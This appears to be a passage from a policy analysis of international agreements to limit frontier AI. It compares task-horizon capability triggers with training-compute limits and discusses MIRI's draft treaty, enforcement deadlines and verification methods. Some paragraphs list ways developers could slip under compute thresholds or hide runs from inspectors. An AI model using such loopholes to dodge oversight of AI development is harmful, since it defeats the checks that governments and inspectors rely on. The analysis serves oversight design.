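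The evidence from 2026 is harder to interpret, because the step to Opus 4.6 is very uncertain and the 2.9-fold step to Claude Mythos Preview is only an estimate. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that scores from Anthropic's internal models rule this out, and that including the recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. dprkay's refit showed that a jump followed by faster progress is still possible.

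How much the horizon grew between tests matters more to the operator than whether the cause was a jump or an acceleration. Suppose one test had found a model just below the trigger and the next came after a 2.9-fold step like the one to Mythos Preview. The protection would have fallen from 95% to 92% with fourfold intervals, and to 59% with tests at every doubling, because the margin is smaller. Frequent tests justify a higher trigger only if they also catch improvements that do not come from compute.

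An agreement could therefore require a test whenever a developer substantially changes its training recipe or starts a new stage of reinforcement learning, even if compute has hardly grown. Testing internal models would also break some of the large jumps in the public record into smaller ones. Neither kind of test would help if a single change took a model from below the trigger to above the danger level before anyone could test it.

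## Pairing a horizon trigger with a compute limit

A safety margin can cover ordinary growth between tests, but one very large training run can exceed it. Suppose the danger level is 160 hours, the trigger is 31 hours, and the best model is just under the trigger. If a developer then trains a model with ten times the compute, and the compute exponent is 0.7, the new model's horizon would be about 155 hours before any gain from better algorithms. Testing checkpoints might catch this model during training, but a test of the finished model would come too late.

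A compute limit would forbid such a run before it started. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for such agreements and found that most would regulate models by their training compute.

### MIRI's case for counting compute

MIRI would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them, according to the notes on its draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). But the notes add that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that waiting to measure the trained model is risky because a dangerous one may be impossible to contain. A developer can estimate compute accurately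 before a run begins, and outsiders can check how much was used by monitoring the chips. Compute also tracks ability reasonably well, especially if an agreement restricts research on better algorithms.

Scher and colleagues give another reason to act early. Once someone has trained a model that can do great harm or automate much of AI research, an agreement has to control how people use it as well as what they train. They think checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing one is being used for forbidden work. In August 2025, they saw no obvious sign that using existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. METR later found that AI probably drove much of Anthropic's speed-up, which makes their assessment less certain, so a limit on training alone would protect less now than when they wrote the draft.

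The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code, its data and a compute estimate, and inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no approval. The draft would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including for models that predate the agreement.

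Under MIRI's draft, an international technical body could ask for checkpoints during a monitored run and order a pause if it found worrying capabilities or behaviour. It could also test finished models and use the results to revise the limits. The draft already pairs a compute limit with capability tests, but it does not define "worrying". A horizon trigger could help by providing a definition.

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about a million dollars. It would use less compute than DeepSeek-V3's training run, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and far less than today's largest runs. MIRI calls its 10²⁴ limit a gamble and writes that "nobody knows how many FLOP you need to train an ASI" (artificial superintelligence). It chose a low number because it thinks a limit that is too high would be much worse than one that is too low and loses some of AI's benefits.

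The compute thresholds in other proposals differ by a factor of up to 10,000, which also shows how little anyone knows about the right number. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's draft treaty would start regulating models at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge's at 10²³, a proposal by Robert Trager and others at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI's at 10²⁵. Part of the spread is because some thresholds trigger oversight and others a stop. Miotti and Wasil's draft, for example, would impose a moratorium only at 10²⁴.

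### What a count of operations misses

GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, a reversal that *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls the first of its kind in a decade. GPT-5 was still the stronger model because of its post-training. A limit on pretraining compute alone could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5.

Compute predicts the best performance developers can achieve more reliably than it predicts the performance of any one model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares the scores of models before and after post-training. Pretrained models often scored lower than models trained with less compute, but the top scores after post-training rose steadily with compute. This result supports a compute ceiling, which is meant to limit the best possible model.

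MIRI's post-training limit covers some of what a pretraining limit would miss, though perhaps not enough. If the chips worked at the same rate as in V3's pretraining, the reinforcement learning that gave DeepSeek's R1-Zero its large gain in mathematics took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly MIRI's limit. The true count may have been lower, because chips perform fewer operations per hour when generating text. As worded, MIRI's limit also applies to each run, so negotiators would have to specify that several post-training runs on the same model count together.

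As algorithms improve, runs within a fixed compute limit can reach longer horizons. Suppose today's largest runs use 1,000 times MIRI's limit and produce a horizon of 40 hours. If the horizon grows as compute to the power of 0.7, a run at the limit with the same algorithms would produce a horizon of about 19 minutes. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, runs at the limit would reach 82 hours in about seven years. That is the longest measured horizon that is safe with a danger level of 160 hours and an error factor of 1.95. In December 2025, MIRI argued that catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match what others have already done, might be 60-fold a year. At that rate, runs at the limit would reach 82 hours in less than two years.

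For this reason, the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues worry less about steady progress, which gives warning, than about a sudden advance like the Transformer, which cut the compute needed about sevenfold. They say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative.

Another gap is the computing used for inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing compute thresholds in law and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. In its example, a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design needs only 10²⁴ in another that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. It also cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list other ways to stay under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and expanding an already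 trained model.

An agreement must also define which compute counts toward the limit. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, notes that most estimates of training compute cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve a model before its release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. A horizon trigger needs the broader definition because post-training has produced some of the largest gains in horizons.

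### Compute as a filter, or capability as the test

Many supporters of compute thresholds do not want a threshold alone to stop a training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that selects models for reporting and tests. Because large runs cost millions of dollars, the filter would spare small companies and academics. The article also recommends having a way to update the threshold.

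Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty based on this idea. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. A measured or forecast horizon above a set value could be one ground for a pause.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) reverse these roles. Their "Compute Pause Button" would stop training runs based on compute alone, because tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. They would use broad capability tests to recalibrate the limit, lowering it if a new model matched the previous best performance with less compute.

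Task horizons suit this second role well. If a new model reaches the same horizon as an old one with a third of the compute, the regulator can cut the limit to a third of its current level. Consistent errors in the human times largely cancel out in this comparison.

Critics of compute limits would give capabilities or risk priority over compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, who argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and calls fixed thresholds shortsighted. Under several of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, including Alaga and Schuett's for coordinated pauses, whether development could continue would depend on test results.

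In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest capping the capability of the models that companies may use to automate AI research. In the simplest version, a company could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long run, they would prefer independent assessors to estimate each company's total risk and the government to set a maximum, such as a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. They accept that such estimates are subjective, which makes the system easier for an incompetent or malicious government to abuse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, also favours outside evaluators. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe but says this does not mean halting training.

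It is harder to justify stopping a run with a capability test than to justify letting it continue. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A company ordered to stop because of a long horizon could likewise argue that the horizon doesn't prove its model is dangerous. A compute limit avoids that argument because nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous, but it will also stop some runs that would have been harmless.

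### Four designs

The parties could use either rule alone or combine them in two ways:

| Design | What stops a run | When | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon trigger alone | A forecast or test result above the trigger | Before the run, at a checkpoint, or after training | A large step passes the danger level before any test; the parties dispute the measurement |
| Compute limit alone | The planned or counted number of operations | Before the run, or when the count reaches the limit | Horizons grow under the limit; harmless large runs never happen |
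| Limit that freezes at a set horizon | A ban on larger runs once any model passes the set horizon | From the next run onward | Developers rush to finish large runs first; algorithms keep improving |
| Compute released in steps | The developer uses up its approved compute | At the end of each step, unless a test permits another | Tests understate the horizon; officials approve too easily; a cheap change brings a large gain |

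A horizon trigger alone can stop a run in time if models improve in small steps and developers must submit checkpoints. It protects least against an unusually large run, because the forecast is uncertain and the developer has the strongest financial reason to dispute it.

A compute limit alone is the clearest instruction, but unless the parties also test the models trained under it, they will not notice when a run of the permitted size has become dangerous.

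A freeze leaves developers unrestricted until there is evidence that models are approaching the danger level. Suppose it begins at a measured horizon of 31 hours. Without the freeze, if compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, the horizon could reach the danger level of 160 hours in about six months, allowing for measurement error. With compute frozen and algorithms still improving, it would take about 15 months. The freeze would therefore give the parties about nine more months to agree on restrictions on research.

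If the freeze set the limit at the size of the largest run so far, every developer would have a reason to complete a very large run before the freeze began. The parties could avoid this by choosing the limit when they sign the agreement. They would also need a rule for runs already under way, since a larger model may be in training when another model triggers the freeze.

The end of a freeze is dangerous too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause mathematically, points out that developers' stock of computing hardware keeps growing while they wait, so they have more of it at each later level of capability than they would have without the pause. If the freeze ended when developers could train with five times the compute allowed during it, one run could triple the task horizon even without better algorithms.

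If a developer receives permission for compute in fixed steps, the run stops when it has used the amount allowed so far. It stays stopped if the test is late or the parties disagree about it, whereas under the other designs that rely on tests, a delay lets training continue. The drawback is idle time during every test, and the regulator needs tasks long enough to measure each new model.

Lifland and colleagues propose a related rule that covers all of a company's compute. For example, a company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety work that it publishes. The government would adjust these shares as measured capabilities changed. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping capabilities research at 15%. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly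 improves AI, by a year.

Unlike a limit on single runs, budget shares also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms, but they do not limit the size of any one run. Over a year, 15% of a company's computing equals nearly eight weeks of work by all its chips, and the company could use much of that on a single model, so a horizon trigger would still need a limit for each run.

### How high the ceiling can be

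The safety-margin rule gives the highest safe trigger for a given amount of compute growth. Solving it for compute gives the largest run that the parties can allow after a given measurement. Let *C*₀ be the training compute of the latest tested model and *H*₀ its measured horizon. If horizons follow the power law that Whitfill and colleagues tested, and algorithms stay the same, a run with compute *C* should produce a horizon of

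$$H_0\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The test may have understated the horizon by an error factor *f*, so the parties should multiply this by *f* and require the result to stay at or below the danger level. The largest allowed run is then

$$C_{\max} = C_0\left(\frac{Y_{\text{danger}}}{f\,H_0}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

Suppose the measured horizon is 16 hours, the danger level is 160 hours, *f* is 1.95 and γ is 0.7. Multiplying 16 by 1.95 gives 31.2 hours, so the horizon can grow by a factor of 160/31.2, or 5.13. Raising 5.13 to the power 1/0.7 gives 10.3, so the ceiling is about ten times *C*₀.

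A higher compute exponent γ gives a lower ceiling, because each extra unit of compute lengthens the horizon more. The ceiling would be 38 times *C*₀ with γ at 0.45, but only about five times *C*₀ with γ at 1.0. A cautious regulator should therefore use a γ near the top of the plausible range.

The ceiling also has to allow for post-training after the test, so a high compute limit is safe only with a strict limit on post-training. If further post-training could double the horizon, the ceiling falls from ten times *C*₀ to 3.8 times. If it could lengthen the horizon 16-fold, as happened between GPT-4o and o3, the ceiling falls to a fifth of *C*₀, and even a repeat of the last run would exceed it.

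In a stepped system, the same formula sets the size of each step:

| Measured horizon of the latest model | Largest next run, compared with that model's compute |
|---|---|
| 16 hours | 10 times |
| 31 hours | 4 times |
| 40 hours | 2.8 times |
| 60 hours | 1.6 times |
| 82 hours | No larger run |

The best public models now have a task horizon of about 40 hours, which leaves room for a training run 2.8 times as large. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, developers will reach that size in about eight months.

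Better algorithms lower the ceiling even if nobody trains a larger model. If they become *a* times as efficient each year, the ceiling after *t* years is *C*_max divided by *a* to the power *t*. With threefold progress each year, the ceiling in the 16-hour example falls from 10.3 times *C*₀ to 3.4 times after one year, and below *C*₀ after a little over two. In the 40-hour example, it falls below *C*₀ after 11 months. Unless the parties had also slowed research, they would then have to forbid runs of a size that companies had already completed.

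A limit must still be safe on the last day before its next revision, so the parties have to divide it in advance by the progress they expect until then. More frequent revisions let them start with a higher limit. For the 16-hour example, the highest starting limits are:

| Time between revisions | Algorithms improve threefold a year | Algorithms improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.4 times *C*₀ | 1.7 times *C*₀ |
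| Six months | 6.0 times *C*₀ | 4.2 times *C*₀ |
| Two months | 8.6 times *C*₀ | 7.7 times *C*₀ |
| One month | 9.4 times *C*₀ | 8.9 times *C*₀ |

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would have governments review the limit at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues also cite Heim and Koessler, who think revisions may be necessary every couple of months. The table supports the shorter interval, particularly because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

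How the parties revise the limit may matter as much as how often. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it, so either country could undo an emergency cut. A safer rule would lower the limit automatically each quarter, by 24% if algorithms improve threefold a year, and require both countries to agree before stopping the decline.

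The parties also need to decide how the restrictions will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends halting for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safe development. Countries could sign before those conditions were settled, and could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances. However, they would have to set the end date without knowing how far algorithms will have advanced by then. The ceiling formula could set the size of the first runs after the halt.

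### Who orders the stop and how fast it works

Under MIRI's draft, the power to stop a run is strongest before it begins, when an inspector from either the United States or China can block it by withholding approval. During the run, the technical body can order a pause, but either country can veto the body's decisions. On a plain reading, either could therefore block an order against one of its own companies. Releasing compute in steps would avoid this problem, since nobody would need to order a pause.

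A single government could act without a treaty. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could make its companies slow down with essentially no further preparation. For a temporary pause, it could require them to use all their compute to serve customers, which would be simpler to enforce than a limit on each type of research. Miotti and Wasil propose that countries regularly rehearse emergency plans, including how to halt a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit.

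A developer that cooperates can stop quickly by saving a checkpoint and ending the job. If the developer refuses, the time available to stop the run depends on how many chips it uses. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, Nvidia chips that were common in 2025, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, 1,000 chips would take 12 days, 10,000 would take 28 hours, and 100,000 would take less than three hours.

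The draft's deadlines are much too long for the largest sites. A country accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It has 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site. In that time, 100,000 H100s could perform more than eight times the permitted number of operations. Enforcing a limit as low as MIRI's therefore requires permanent monitoring at large data centres and a way to shut down the chips immediately.

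A delay would matter less with a limit near the size of today's largest runs. If a run takes 120 days to reach the limit, another five days add about 4% to its compute. With γ at 0.7, that lengthens the horizon by only 3%, far less than the error of any test.

The fastest way for an outside party to cut off computing would be a mechanism on the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest chips that enforce a ceiling on operations, chips that work only with a valid licence, and automatic shutdown of clusters that exceed a threshold. Licences would suit a stepped system because each licence could cover one step. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms that could resist tampering by a capable government would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might be ready in months. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and the draft requires owners to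 switch off any chips whose use the inspectors can't verify.

If a country refused to comply, the draft would require others to put pressure on it, starting with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. The draft also allows cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues argue that saying so openly strengthens deterrence. With enforcement this severe, an error in measuring compute or horizon could have very serious consequences, which is a reason to base the final limit on the measure that is easiest to check.

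### How others can check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. The draft gives countries 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into registered sites. Scher and colleagues say intelligence agencies could probably find undeclared data centres of 10,000 H100s or more, but clusters of fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the main processors for AI chips, so inspectors could follow the chips from there.

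The next problem is distinguishing training from ordinary use. Large training runs require chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could slow the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still serve customers but would be of little use in a large run. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of a declared job on other chips and compare the results. Scher describes this research as early-stage and warns that better methods for training across distant sites could defeat the limits on connections. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to distinguish from ordinary use because much of its computing goes into generating text, as it does when chips serve customers.

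Company records could fill some of the gap. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every job and that independent auditors check the logs. They think the basic version would not withstand a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If a company understated the compute of one run by 6%, the forecast horizon would be off by only about 4%. But 6% of a company's computing for a year equals three weeks' use of all its chips, which might be enough for a substantial hidden run.

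Amodei considers giving evaluators employee-like access the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. These evaluators could notice a change in the training method that leaves the compute count unchanged, and call for a new horizon test. Governments are less likely to admit a rival's evaluators to military sites. The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections of undeclared sites a year in each country, but the United States and China must both agree to each one. If either refused an inspection on its own territory, the other would have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

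With a horizon trigger, the parties must trust the test as well as the count of operations. Under MIRI's draft, officials of the technical body would test models at secure sites and could give governments a summary of the results, but a country would not get access to a rival's model without the owner's permission. This protects trade secrets but makes it hard for the country to confirm that a rival's model scoring just below the trigger performed as well as it could. A compute limit would still cap the size of a training run if an error in the test went undetected.
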